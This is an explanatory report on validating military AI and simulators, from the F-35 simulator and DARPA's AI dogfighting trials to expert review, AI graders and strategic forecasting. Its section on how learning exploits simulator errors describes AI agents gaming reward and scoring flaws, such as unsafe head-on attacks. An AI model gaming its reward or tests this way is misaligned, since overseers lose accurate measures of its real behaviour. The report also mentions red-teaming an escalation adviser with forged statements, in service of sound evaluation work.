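The F-35 fighter's operational test shows why simulators are needed, though human pilots rather than AI fly the aircraft. To finish the test, the F-35 had to fly 64 missions in the Joint Simulation Environment, where real pilots sit in mock cockpits and fly simulated F-35s that run the aircraft's software. The missions set the F-35 against modern enemy defences in realistic numbers, which no open-air range could stage. The programme had 16 machines that imitated modern air-defence radars, far fewer than a major power's network would have. The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, wrote in its annual report for 2020 that only actual combat against such an enemy could replace the simulator.

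Real flights were still needed to validate the simulator. DOT&E warned that without open-air data, the simulator might misrepresent the F-35 and mislead the military and Congress. Flights against a few imitation radars can show whether the simulated aircraft detects and responds to them as the real one does, but not whether the models of foreign missiles are right or how dozens of radars would work together. The 64 missions therefore involved a good deal of extrapolation.

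The F-35 programme planned to have the simulator running by the end of 2017. The Pentagon had expected to approve full-rate production in December 2019 but postponed the decision because of the simulator, Host reported in *Pentagon delays F-35 full-rate production decision by 13 months*. In August 2020 the programme office concluded that the simulator did not fully represent the F-35's capabilities, according to GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter*. The simulator still wasn't ready in January 2023, when Navy Times' *DOD delays key F-35 tests, lowering chance of 2023 production decision* reported that further validation problems could disrupt the schedule again.

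By then the operational test team had proposed joining the group validating the simulator and taking over management of the whole simulator programme, which AFOTEC, the Air Force's operational test centre, calls a non-traditional approach. The team did both, which sped up the work, and it knew more than most about flight testing. But it also needed an accredited simulator to finish its own test, so the people checking the simulator now had a stake in the result. The test's executive committee accredited the simulator on 1 September 2023, and pilots completed the last of the 64 missions on 21 September.

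The Pentagon approved full-rate production in March 2024, four years and three months later than it had expected in 2019. Validation caused only part of the delay, because the programme also had contract disputes, trouble integrating its models and a pandemic. Production continued in the meantime, and Breaking Defense (2023) counted more than 900 F-35s already built when the missions ended. The simulator allowed the Pentagon to complete the test and gave pilots a place to train against dense defences, but the results came too late to affect those aircraft. Outsiders can't assess the effectiveness results, which are classified and left out of DOT&E's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)*.

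The accreditation also covered only one version of the aircraft. DOT&E's *F-35 Lightning II* describes plans to validate the simulator again for newer F-35 software, with accreditation due early in the fiscal year that began in October 2026. The programme had contracted for only one aircraft model after the following year's release, which DOT&E considered unacceptable.

### The AlphaDogfight Trials

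Unlike human pilots, who bring skills from outside to the F-35 simulator, an AI pilot that learns in a simulator gets its skills there, including any bad habits the simulator rewards. In 2019 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began the Air Combat Evolution programme to develop AI pilots that humans would trust in a dogfight. DARPA planned to start in simulation, move to small drones and finish with full-size aircraft such as the F-16.

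The programme began with a simulated competition, the AlphaDogfight Trials. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) describes it from the perspective of the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, which built the simulator and evaluated the entries. In the early rounds, AI agents from eight teams fought laboratory-written opponents, ranging from an aircraft that flew straight and level to one that had learned by fighting copies of itself. In later rounds, the teams' agents fought each other. All the fights were constructive simulations.

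*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021), written mostly by members of the second-placed Lockheed Martin team, describes the rules. An agent adjusted its simulated F-16's controls 50 times a second. It damaged its opponent without firing bullets, whenever the opponent was 500 to 3,000 feet away and inside a narrow cone in front of the agent's aircraft. The damage per second fell linearly with distance, from 1 at 500 feet to zero at 3,000 feet. An aircraft lost if it took too much damage or descended below 1,000 feet.

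The simulator also gave each agent its opponent's exact position, speed, orientation and remaining health, with no sensor noise. A real pilot has to use radar and eyesight to locate the enemy, and may lose track of it. DeMay and colleagues list this perfect information among the unrealistic features of the trials.

In August 2020 an agent from Heron Systems, a small company, beat Lockheed Martin's agent 16 to 4 in the final. It then fought a graduate of the Air Force's F-16 weapons instructor course, who wore a virtual-reality headset that displayed much the same information as the agent received. The agent won all five fights, mostly with quick, accurate shots as the aircraft met head-on. GTRI, the research institute behind one of the other entries, notes that fighter pilots rarely use that attack and don't normally train in virtual reality.

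The AI's five straight wins show, with 95 percent confidence, only that it would beat this pilot in this simulator more than about 55 percent of the time. Colonel Daniel Javorsek, who ran the programme at DARPA, told reporters, "We pilots never trust anything that's in simulation and modeling alone" (Fortune, 2020).

### From the simulator to the X-62A

In December 2022 AI agents began flying the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16, at Edwards Air Force Base in California. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) explains that the programme skipped tests on small drones, which saved a year or more. Shield AI, two other companies and the Applied Physics Laboratory each flew their own agents with a safety pilot on board. At first the opponents and weapons were simulated. DARPA found no major problems but saw "some differences" from the simulated results,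 as it had expected.

The programme made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023, according to DefenseScoop (2024). Kohler (2024) reports in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* that the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over those flights, an average of nearly 5,000 per flight. The line count is a crude measure because it doesn't distinguish new features from repairs of faults that the simulator had missed. But with so many changes, the flights tested a succession of versions and can't be treated as 21 trials of one system.

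In September 2023 the X-62A flew against a real F-16 with a human pilot for the first time. The test started with defensive manoeuvres and moved on to nose-to-nose attacks, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour. Neither DARPA nor the Air Force Research Laboratory disclosed who won, according to The Washington Times (2024). Outsiders therefore can't compare the live results with the 5–0 score in the simulator.

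Accounts differ on whether the safety pilots had to switch off the AI. Kohler writes that they never had to during the dogfights. Josh Wallin of CNAS, quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*, said that many of the novel behaviours that had excited the developers in simulation led test pilots to shut it off. Both could be right if the shut-offs happened on earlier flights, before the engineers had changed the software. But Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024) reports that the pilots never had to take over flying at all, which makes that explanation less plausible.

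Shield AI gives a more specific example of what simulation had missed. Before a live flight, the company expected its agent to win more than 90 percent of fights it began on the offensive and to lose fewer than 10 percent of those it began on the defensive. But pilots on early flights found that the AI closed in too aggressively for a gunshot. They suggested a rule of thumb that limited its closing speed according to its distance from the opponent. Engineers added the rule to the training, and the company reports that precision and safety improved immediately. Because the company is describing its own product, its account of the fault is probably more reliable than its account of the improvement.

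The flights also left out much of what makes air combat hard. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), written by an Air Force test pilot, notes that the X-62A did not use real sensors or face enemy jamming and other interference. Its opponents cooperated with the test. The AI had shown that it could manoeuvre a real jet, but it had not yet fought using the incomplete information that radar provides.

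### How learning exploits simulator errors

The AI's head-on attacks in 2020 suited the competition's scoring rules, which counted damage whenever the agent pointed its nose at a nearby opponent. Pope and colleagues do not list collision among the ways to lose. The Washington Times reported that the AI had not yet learned the rules that keep pilots safe. A pilot in a real aircraft would have to consider the risk of collision in a close head-on pass.

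This is a general risk of reinforcement learning, in which software tries many actions and comes to favour those that earn the most reward. If an error in the simulator makes an action more rewarding than it should be, the software will tend to learn that action. Suppose an agent tries 1,000 manoeuvres, each of which would win half of real fights. Each manoeuvre's simulated win rate is off by a random amount, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The agent keeps the manoeuvre with the highest simulated win rate. On average, this manoeuvre will win about 66 percent of simulated fights but only 50 percent of real ones.

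Developers can introduce similar errors themselves. An agent may fly for a long time before it scores a hit by chance, so they often give it smaller rewards along the way, for example for getting behind its opponent. DeMay and colleagues warn that these extra rewards can encourage unintended behaviour. The drone recogniser, which learns from labelled pictures, can make the same sort of mistake. If simulated launchers cast slightly sharper shadows than simulated lorries, it may learn to tell them apart by their shadows.

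Comparing a simulator with flights by humans isn't enough to validate it for an AI pilot, because the agent may have learned manoeuvres that no human pilot flies, and the simulator may be least accurate during those manoeuvres. Testers also need live data on what the agent does.

More simulated runs reduce only sampling error, the chance variation that comes from a limited number of runs. If the recogniser finds launchers on 90 percent of simulated flights, the 95 percent margin of error is about 6 percentage points after 100 runs, 0.6 after 10,000 and 0.06 after a million. But if the real rate is 75 percent because the simulated netting hides too little, the estimate is still 15 points too high after a million runs. This is model error, which shrinks only when someone improves the model. Sixty live flights would have a margin of about 11 points but would nearly always give a better estimate.

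### Randomised settings and repeated live comparison

Developers can discourage an agent from exploiting a simulator's errors by varying the simulator's settings from run to run, including the aircraft's weight, control delay, wind and sensor noise. A trick that works only when the controls respond instantly will then fail in most runs, so the agent will learn not to rely on it.

The Have Remy project tested this approach in 2025. According to Aerospace America, students at the Air Force Test Pilot School worked with Lockheed Martin to train AI agents to evade missiles in simplified, randomised simulations, then flew the agents on the X-62A. BoltFlight's *Lockheed Martin Tactical AI Flies Live Missile-Evasion Tests*, a less established source, reports more than 100 test points (individual planned manoeuvres or checks). It also reports that engineers used a detailed simulator calibrated to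 the X-62A before the live flights. If so, the project can't show how much of its success came from randomisation.

Randomisation covers only the simulator settings someone thought to vary. If every version of the simulator leaves out the enemy's decoys, the agent will never learn to deal with them. Varying the settings very widely also has a drawback, because an agent trained to handle a huge range of aircraft may fly its actual one too cautiously.

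Repeatedly comparing a simulation with live tests can reveal what its designers left out. Shield AI's engineers changed their agent between flights in response to pilots' comments, and the Air Force Research Laboratory reports that crews could switch the X-62A's autonomy software in minutes. Each flight can also supply data for correcting the simulator, but if engineers use every flight this way, the simulator's agreement with those flights is weak evidence that it is accurate. They need to set some flights aside to check it afterwards, just as testers withhold a dataset from a recogniser's developers.

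Another approach limits the harm from any errors that remain. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes software that keeps an aircraft within set safety limits. In September 2024 the software passed all 14 test points on the X-62A, including some in which the pilot deliberately tried to break the limits. A human was flying in these tests, so they did not show how the software would work with an AI pilot. Even if the test points were independent and equally difficult, 14 successes would show only that the success rate is above about 81 percent.

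By July 2026 AI had moved beyond the one-of-a-kind X-62A to a standard F-16. DARPA (2026) announced that an AI agent had flown one fitted with a kit that lets the pilot switch between human and AI control. The kit connects to the aircraft's sensors as well as its flight controls. DARPA plans to use a group of these F-16s to test several AI agents at once in fights beyond visual range. A pilot at that distance depends largely on sensors and data from other aircraft, so the simulators used for training will have to reproduce errors in both. The modified F-16s could provide the live sensor data needed to check the simulated errors.

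## Expert review

Armies usually ask experienced officers to judge the plan for a campaign that nobody has fought, because engineers can't check it against real events as they can check an air-combat simulator against real flights. The term "expert review" covers this and several other activities, which are used to answer different questions.

### What each kind of review asks

In face validation, experts judge only whether a model looks right. According to a US Army pamphlet quoted by the Dupuy Institute, which studies historical combat data, the method is subject to the experts' biases and is a starting point for fuller validation. Christopher Lawrence, the institute's director, writes that fuller validation very rarely follows and that he has never seen a face-validation report. He has an interest in promoting tests against past battles, because his institute builds databases for them,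 but a review is hard to defend without a written record.

In panel scoring, reviewers rate how well particular outputs meet stated criteria. They might mark each of the escalation adviser's estimates for consistency and use of evidence. Because the marks are numbers, people can easily mistake them for scores against ground truth.

A red team looks for ways to make the system fail, as the opposing unit does in a field trial. To test the escalation adviser, it might plant forged press statements and see how much the adviser's estimate changes. A red team can show that a weakness exists, but not how often it would matter in war. If the team finds nothing, the system may still have weaknesses that the team lacked the time or ideas to find.

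Two red teams working separately can give a rough idea of how many faults remain. Suppose one finds 12 faults and the other finds 10, with 6 in common. The second team found half of the faults the first team found. If it also found half of all the faults, there are about 20, and the two teams have found 16 of them. The true total is probably higher, because both teams tend to find the easy ones.

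Legal review assesses whether a state may use a weapon at all. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires member states to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon, means or method of warfare in some or all circumstances. The United States has not ratified the protocol but reviews weapons under its own rules. Lawyers need test results to make this judgment. A munition that fired on the recogniser's marks might be lawful over an empty desert and unlawful over a busy road, where four marks in five were wrong. Lawyers dispute whether software that only advises counts as a means or method of warfare.

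The United States requires a policy review for some autonomous weapons under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09. Under the January 2023 version, senior officials, including the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, review a weapon before formal development and again before fielding. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that the directive also requires training in the system's limitations and an interface that trained operators can readily understand. Some weapons are exempt from this review. Breaking Defense reported that these include supervised systems that protect uncrewed vehicles by firing at equipment rather than people.

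The 2023 requirements may no longer apply. On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. Senator Ruben Gallego has warned against a revision that shortens testing or weakens safeguards. CSIS wants the definition of an autonomous weapon to include software that selects targets. Even under that definition, this review would probably not cover the escalation adviser, because it does not select targets.

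### The DASH experiments

In 2025 the US Air Force ran three experiments in Las Vegas called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). Software developers had about two weeks to build planning tools, and the Air Force compared the results with the work of military staff. After the first experiment, the Air Force claimed that AI had made planning seven times faster without adding mistakes.

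The second, in July, was about choosing a weapon for each target. Six company teams and one military team took part. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* reported that the software was about as accurate as the human teams and generated 30 times as many options. The third, in September, was about planning whole courses of action, such as rerouting aircraft from a damaged base or protecting a drifting navy ship. Seven teams again took part, with operators from the United States, Canada and Britain. According to SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*, the operators included junior and senior people.

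| Experiment and measure | Human staff | Software |
|---|---|---|
| DASH 2, speed | 3 plans in about 16 minutes | 10 plans in about 8 seconds |
| DASH 2, valid recommendations | No percentage published | 70% for one tool |
| DASH 3, speed | About 19 minutes | Under one minute |
| DASH 3, viable plans | 48% | 97% for the best tool |

The speeds for DASH 2 come from Major General Robert Claude, who worked on the project. They differ 400-fold, but he added that not all of the software's plans were viable. He described the errors as subtle in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he gave the example that a plan might choose a weapon with an infrared sensor without allowing for cloud. He expected humans would have to check the plans for the foreseeable future.

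Having officers check the solutions AI tools produce could use up much of the time the tools save. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. At one minute per solution, an officer would need 100 hours to check 6,000 of them. If 70 percent were valid, the officer would have to find the 1,800 that weren't.

The DASH 3 percentages measure the share of plans that were "viable and tactically valid". DVIDS's *Human-Machine Teaming in Battle Management*, the official account, doesn't say who judged the plans, what criteria they used, or whether they knew which plans came from software. It quotes a participant, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who called some of the AI's outputs "about 80% solutions", so a plan may have counted as viable and still needed work.

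The 97 percent is also the score of the best of several tools. If seven tools all had a true rate of 80 percent and judges scored 20 plans from each, there would be a 39 percent chance that at least one tool scored 95 percent or more by luck. The Air Force hasn't published the number of plans, so outsiders can't tell how much luck contributed to the 97 percent.

Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the work, gave further reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers had deliberately put the operators under stress and given them unfamiliar problems. One operator was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The company behind the best tool had reformatted the spreadsheets and translated the written briefing for its software. Ohlund said none of the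 tools was ready for operational use.

The gap between 48 and 97 percent is too large to dismiss, but it comes from comparing one well-prepared tool with staff working outside their usual jobs. A fairer test would also include experienced staff working on familiar problems, and its judges wouldn't know whether staff or the tool had written each plan.

### A panel study of planning briefs

Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues (2026) published the criteria and data for *MA-Bench*, which tested 20 language models on mission analysis, the planning step in which a staff works out what the problem is before anyone proposes a solution. Planning experts invented ten crises, each with ten to twelve incomplete and partly contradictory documents, and wrote 1,257 pass-or-fail items for grading the models' briefs. In one crisis, US forces are protecting civilians in Cuba and have orders to prepare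 separately for regime change. To pass one item, a brief must recognise the tension between those tasks.

Narrow items like this leave graders less room to reward good prose. They also expose omissions, which are easy to overlook in a fluent brief and made up about 60 percent of the missed requirements. Briefs lose marks for dangerous moves, such as treating an unconfirmed report as fact. The best model got 62 percent of the items right. Across all models, briefs met 58 percent of the requirements that were stated outright in a single document, but only 33 percent of those that called for inference.

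The study's main weakness is that no human staff wrote briefs from the same documents, so a typical staff could score higher or lower than 62 percent. Another is that a language model did the grading. Four qualified planners checked a sample of 190 verdicts, but they didn't see the source documents either, so they could judge whether a brief met an item but not whether it was a sound reading of the crisis. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues acknowledge both limits. Three of the four authors work for Scale AI, which sells AI evaluation services, so a replication by outsiders would be valuable. It could mix human and AI briefs, hide who wrote them, and ask planners who had read the documents to rate each brief as a whole.

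### Agreement and correctness

Expert review studies usually report how often reviewers agree, but a simple percentage can be misleading. Suppose reviewers A and B read the same 100 plans, and each approves 90.

| | B approves | B rejects |
|---|---|---|
| A approves | 82 | 8 |
| A rejects | 8 | 2 |

They agree on 84 plans. But two reviewers who each approved 90 percent of plans at random would be expected to approve 81 of the same plans (0.9 × 0.9) and reject 1 of the same plans (0.1 × 0.1), so they would agree on 82 by chance. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, divides the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible:

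κ = (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.11

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It is low here because the reviewers rejected mostly different plans. B approved 8 of the 10 plans that A rejected, and a commander would want to know why they disagreed.

Kappa also depends on how many plans the reviewers approve. If each had approved 50 and they had still agreed on 84, kappa would be 0.68. Studies should therefore report the full table as well as kappa.

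Agreement among the four planners who checked the MA-Bench verdicts was 0.42 on a version of kappa for more than two raters. The planners split evenly on 26 of the 190 verdicts, even though they applied narrow written criteria. Officers asked only whether a plan is "viable" would probably agree less.

Even perfect agreement doesn't show that reviewers are right. Suppose A and B approve the same 90 plans and reject the same 10, so kappa is 1. Thirty of the approved plans involve refuelling aircraft over a neighbouring country that closed its airspace that morning, but both reviewers are using the previous day's briefing. A third of their approvals are therefore wrong, and a third reviewer with the same briefing would make the same mistake. The statistical correction for repeated looks at one launcher also applies to reviewers whose errors are correlated. Ten reviewers whose errors have a correlation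 of 0.5 provide less information than two independent reviewers.

Reviewers who helped build a system are especially likely to share its errors. *Strategic Doctrine Language Models (sdLM)* (Imanov, Yilmaz and Kulali, 2026) reports that its planning system averaged 8.42 out of 10 for quality. The paper describes 47 senior strategists who helped set the system's requirements, 47 who annotated its training plans and 47 who evaluated it. If these were the same people, as seems likely, the score may mostly show that the system learned what its judges like.

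### When to trust an expert's judgement

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman had spent decades documenting errors of judgement, while his fellow psychologist Gary Klein had studied how firefighters and nurses make good decisions quickly. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that expert intuition deserves trust under two conditions. The environment must be regular enough that what the expert notices reliably indicates what will happen next, and the expert must have had long practice with prompt, clear feedback. Confidence is a poor guide to whether an intuition is sound, because people can feel just as sure when neither condition holds.

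Kahneman and Klein cite an earlier review by James Shanteau that listed photo interpreters among the professions with good judgement and intelligence analysts among those with poor judgement. The people who might check the drone recogniser's marks resemble photo interpreters, and those who might review the escalation adviser resemble intelligence analysts. An imagery analyst may see thousands of vehicles and later learn what many of them were, while a specialist on the rival state may see five serious crises in a career, under different leaders.

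Philip Tetlock, another psychologist, collected tens of thousands of forecasts for *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) from 284 people who advised or commented on politics and economics for a living. On average they did about as well as random guessing, and worse than simple rules such as assuming that a recent trend would continue. Specialists were hardly more accurate in their own fields than well-informed outsiders. Experts who drew on many ideas did better than those who relied on one big theory, and in Tetlock's later forecasting tournaments some people did much better still.

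These findings are a strong reason not to rely on a panel to judge whether the adviser's 30 percent is right. They are a weaker reason to doubt expert review of plans, because much of a plan isn't a forecast. Kahneman and Klein point out that professionals can be skilled at some parts of their job and not at others. An experienced battle manager has probably learned from exercises how cloud affects an infrared weapon, but has had far less chance to learn how an enemy government reacts to a strike. A panel should therefore score a plan's forecasts separately from the rest of the plan.

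Even a real war may not show clearly whether a plan was good. Pfaff (2026) observes in *From Reliability to Fit* that a plan may fail despite being the best one available, or succeed despite resting on spurious correlations.

### Errors that outcome scores miss

Defenders of expert review can reply that outcome scores also miss important errors, and that experts can catch such errors without predicting how the war will go. Suppose a plan destroys a command post by unlawfully bombing the hospital beside it. A score that counts destroyed targets would record a success, but a military lawyer would reject the plan. Other officers could object that a plan breaks doctrine by leaving a force without reserves, or that it assumes engineers can rebuild a bridge in an afternoon.

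Experts may also recognise when the score is wrong. In Vietnam, the US military measured progress by counting enemy dead, and units exaggerated the figures. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (Gallitelli, 2025) cites Douglas Kinnard's finding that only 2 percent of American commanders considered the body count an effective measure. Kinnard published his study in 1977, so hindsight may have influenced the commanders' answers.

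Expert review is most convincing when a reviewer can name the rule or fact that a plan gets wrong, because other people can check a specific objection but not a score such as six out of ten.

### Language models as graders

Expert reviewers are scarce, and AI systems produce a lot to review. When Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had a second language model regrade their briefs, it produced 131,985 verdicts. A planner who spent 30 seconds on each would need about 1,100 hours. Developers therefore often compare an AI grader's verdicts with people's on a small sample, then let it grade the rest.

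The samples in expert review can be very small. *WARBENCH* (2026) reports that AI graders using a checklist written by military lawyers matched legal experts' verdicts in an average of 88.9 percent of 27 cases, and did worse without the checklist. For a single grader, 24 matches in 27 would be consistent with a true rate of about 71 to 98 percent.

*SALUTE* (2026) compared an AI grader with two defence specialists on 100 questions and found rank correlations of about 0.8. Rank correlation measures how similarly the grader and the specialists order the answers, so a grader that scored every answer 20 points too high could still have a perfect correlation.

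In MA-Bench, the AI grader agreed with the planners' majority on 78 percent of verdicts, with a kappa of 0.54. For the most harmful mistakes, kappa was only 0.21, partly because the grading scheme used "pass" on those items to mean that the brief had made the mistake. The team corrected 13 items after the planners had finished.

AI graders can also favour longer answers, answers in a particular position, and text from their own model family. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues limited briefs to 3,000 words because longer briefs tended to score higher. They also compared graders from three companies and found little sign that any favoured its own company's models.

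War games have had a similar problem for two centuries. After the players move, an adjudicator has to decide what happens, with no correct answer to consult. In the 1820s, umpires of the Prussian game Kriegsspiel used tables and dice. By the 1870s, many relied on their own judgement because the rules were too slow. Modern handbooks call these methods rigid and free adjudication. In semi-rigid adjudication, the umpire starts from a rule and may adjust the result. Stephen Downes-Martin, a specialist in war-game validity, argues that the adjudicator is the dominant player because the rulings determine the conditions in which everyone else acts.

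Epstein (2026), in *Thumb on the scale*, applied these methods to AI judges. He had them rate the difficulty of 378 actions from nine scripted games, keeping the original dice rolls. When the same judge ruled again, 3 to 6 percent of outcomes changed under the semi-rigid method and 14 to 16 percent under the free method. He considers the usual AI grader, which sees some criteria and chooses a score, closest to a free umpire.

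A panel of four AI judges changed 40 of the outcomes that the rulebook alone had produced. It turned 24 failures into successes and 16 successes into failures. The total number of successes rose by only 8, so checking only that total would miss most of the changes.

The experiment used one exercise and has not been peer reviewed. It also measured how stable the rulings were, not whether they were right. The rulebook always gave the same ruling, but it based the difficulty of an action on the player's claim about its chances, so players who overstated their chances were more likely to succeed. Before other adjustments, a player who claimed a 60 percent chance needed at least a 9 on a 20-sided die, while one who claimed 90 percent needed at least a 3.

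War-game handbooks advise adjudicators to record their reasons, take turns in the role and let a red team challenge their rulings. Evaluators can do much the same with AI graders by logging the reason for each verdict, grading some briefs twice and using models from different companies. But they can't rely on disagreement among graders to reveal the doubtful cases. In Epstein's panel, the spread of the judges' ratings did not show which rulings were fragile. Human experts therefore need to check some unanimous verdicts too, using the source documents.

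## Why tactical systems can be tested against outcomes and strategic ones often cannot

Planners who have read the source documents can check whether an AI grader judged a campaign plan soundly. They can't check the plan itself against a war that never took place, whereas the drone recogniser's testers can walk up to a parked launcher and look at it. The usual explanation for this difference is an argument with five premises:

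1. Empirical validation compares a system's outputs with outcomes.
2. It needs many comparable cases.
3. Wars and nuclear crises are rare, and nobody can stage them.
4. Advice that a government follows changes what happens next, so nobody sees what would have happened otherwise.
5. Adversaries adapt, so old cases may not represent new ones.

If all five premises hold, an army with enough money can test a tactical system against outcomes, but many strategic systems can't be tested this way on any budget. The premises are mostly right, but they have exceptions, and these don't closely follow the distinction between tactical and strategic systems.

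Much of the argument comes from older work on computer models of combat. In *Is It You or Your Model Talking?* (1992), James Hodges and James Dewar of RAND, a research organisation that works largely for the US government, set out four conditions for validating a model. *The Case for Repeatable Analysis with Energy Economy Optimization Models* (DeCarolis, Hunter and Sreepathi, 2020) summarises them. The situation must be observable and measurable, its structure must stay constant over time, that structure must also stay constant when conditions the model leaves out vary, and it must be possible to collect ample data for testing the model's predictions.

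A launcher on a test range meets these conditions fairly well, but a rival government in a crisis meets them badly because its leaders change, events outside any model affect them, and serious crises are rare. The government is also only partly observable, since satellites can show its troops but not its intentions.

DeCarolis and colleagues apply the conditions to models that project energy use decades ahead, and conclude that these models meet only the condition on ample data. Craig, Gadgil and Koomey (2002) had faulted energy models only for lack of constancy. The two groups disagree about observation because DeCarolis and colleagues treat an outcome that takes 30 years to arrive as unobservable. A planner who must decide this year can't use a test result that arrives in 30 years. The escalation adviser avoids this problem because it forecasts two weeks ahead, but software that advised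 on a 20-year arms programme would not.

### Comparing outputs with outcomes

The military historian Trevor Dupuy (1990), in *Military History and Validation of Combat Models*, described validation as confirming that a model's outputs are consistent with the real process it represents. Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994), in *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences*, argue that nobody can do this for a natural system, because such systems are never closed and something outside the model can always affect the result.

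Their objection applies to proving that a model is true, which validation for a stated use doesn't require. If validation did require such proof, the drone recogniser couldn't be validated either, since no set of flights proves that it will work tomorrow.

Hodges (1991), in *Six (or So) Things You Can Do with a Bad Model*, argues that a model's purpose should determine how it is checked. If the purpose is prediction, analysts should test the predictions. For other purposes, agreement with reality may not matter, and Hodges prefers to call the check "evaluation" so as not to weaken the word "validation". For example, if crisis staff use advisory software only to gather troop reports on one screen, they can check that it copies each report correctly. Once they rely on a probability it estimates, such as 30 percent, they need outcomes to test the estimate against.

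### The number of comparable cases

Suppose the adviser puts the probability that the rival will escalate at 30 percent in each of 20 comparable crises, when the true probability is 5 percent. Testers could reject the adviser's figure if the rival escalated in no more than two of them. A result that low would occur about 4 percent of the time if the adviser were right, and 92 percent of the time at the true rate. Smaller errors take far more crises to detect. If the true probability were 20 percent, testers would need about 120 crises to have an 80 percent chance of rejecting the adviser's figure, with a 5 percent risk of rejecting it wrongly.

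A single case is occasionally enough to test a system. If the adviser puts the chance of an escalation at one in a thousand and it then happens, the staff have good reason to distrust the adviser. Well-tested theory also reduces the number of cases needed. An engineer who knows a rocket's thrust and weight doesn't need to watch dozens of launches to predict that it will leave the ground.

No comparable theory exists for governments under threat. *Sources of Unresolvable Uncertainties in Weakly Predictive Distributed Virtual Environments* (Millar, Blake and colleagues, 2016) notes that simulation designers often represent people by drawing their actions at random from an assumed distribution. This doesn't work well if the simulation is meant to show how people behave. Drawing on earlier RAND work, Millar and colleagues call a simulation strongly predictive if its forecasts have been shown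 to be accurate, and weakly predictive if it describes parts of the real system but large uncertainties remain. They warn that gaps in knowledge about a system can make a weakly predictive simulation give the same wrong answer every time, even when everyone agrees with that answer.

### Forty years without a false alarm

Only one war has included nuclear attacks, and the country attacked had no nuclear weapons. Governments can't safely stage a nuclear crisis to collect more data, because an exercise realistic enough to frighten a rival might start a war. Lesser crises are more common. The International Crisis Behavior project, an academic database, lists nearly 500 since 1918, but few closely resemble a confrontation between nuclear powers.

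An early-warning system shows how little a long peace can establish. Suppose a system watches for a missile attack for 40 years, about 14,600 days, and never raises a false alarm. If false alarms occur independently at a constant rate of λ a day, the chance of seeing none is e^(−14,600λ). The highest rate consistent with the record at 95 percent confidence is the one that makes this chance 5 percent:

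λ = −ln 0.05 / 14,600 ≈ 0.0002 a day, or 0.075 a year

After four decades without an error, the operators still can't rule out a false alarm about every 13 years. This bound assumes that the system stayed the same. If engineers replaced its software every five years, the current version has run for at most five years without an error, and the bound rises to 0.6 false alarms a year.

The 40 years without an attack provide no information about how well the system detects attacks, because it never had one to detect or miss. Its detection rate could be anything from 0 to 100 percent.

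A leader who receives an alarm has to consider the system's detection rate, its false-alarm rate, and how likely an attack was in the first place. Suppose the system detects 99 percent of attacks and raises 0.075 false alarms a year. If the chance of an attack is one in a thousand each year, about 1 alarm in 77 is real. If it is one in a hundred, about 1 in 9 is real. A much lower false-alarm rate would help, but showing that false alarms occur less than once in a thousand years would take about 3,000 years without one.

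Engineers can learn more about a missile warning system by testing its parts. Warning satellites regularly detect launches of test missiles and space rockets, so their operators know how well they detect a single launch. Engineers can also run simulated attacks through the computers, though in November 1979 data from a simulated Soviet attack appeared on live US warning screens. In September 1983 a Soviet system registered sunlight reflected from clouds as five American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported it as a false alarm. Such incidents help engineers find faults that cause false alarms. But a large attack might include jamming, damaged satellites and hundreds of launches at once, and no country has observed its system under those conditions.

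### Advice that changes the outcome

Suppose the adviser estimates an 80 percent chance of escalation. The government reinforces its border and opens talks, and the rival stands down. The warning may have been right and the response may have worked, or the rival may never have intended to escalate. The staff would see the same events either way. The reinforcements could also frighten the rival into an attack it hadn't planned, and the warning would then appear correct.

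In the spring of 1973, Israel partly mobilised after signs that Egypt might attack, and no attack came. The head of Israeli military intelligence, Eli Zeira, had thought war unlikely, and the outcome strengthened his reputation. He thought war unlikely again that autumn, and in October Egypt and Syria attacked. The lack of an attack in the spring was a poor guide to the quality of his judgement, whether or not Egypt had seriously meant to attack then.

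Random assignment, as in an uplift study, would let evaluators compare outcomes with and without the AI adviser's guidance, but a government would have to toss a coin in each crisis to decide whether to follow it, which no responsible government would do. It could instead record the adviser's estimates without showing them to decision-makers. The estimates then couldn't influence events, but the government would still act on warnings from its human advisers. Evaluators would learn how well the software forecasts the rival's response to the government's actual policy, but not what the rival would have done under a different one.

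Evaluators can also score forecasts that the advice is unlikely to affect, such as whether bridging equipment already on a train will reach the border by Friday. A good record on such questions would show that the adviser interprets troop movements well, but not that it can predict what the rival would do if the government backed down.

Tactical advice can change outcomes too. When a battery fires at a marked vehicle, it destroys the object that had to be identified. But someone can often inspect the wreck, and testers on a range can repeat the engagement with a different battery firing to see how the alternative turns out, which no one can do in a crisis.

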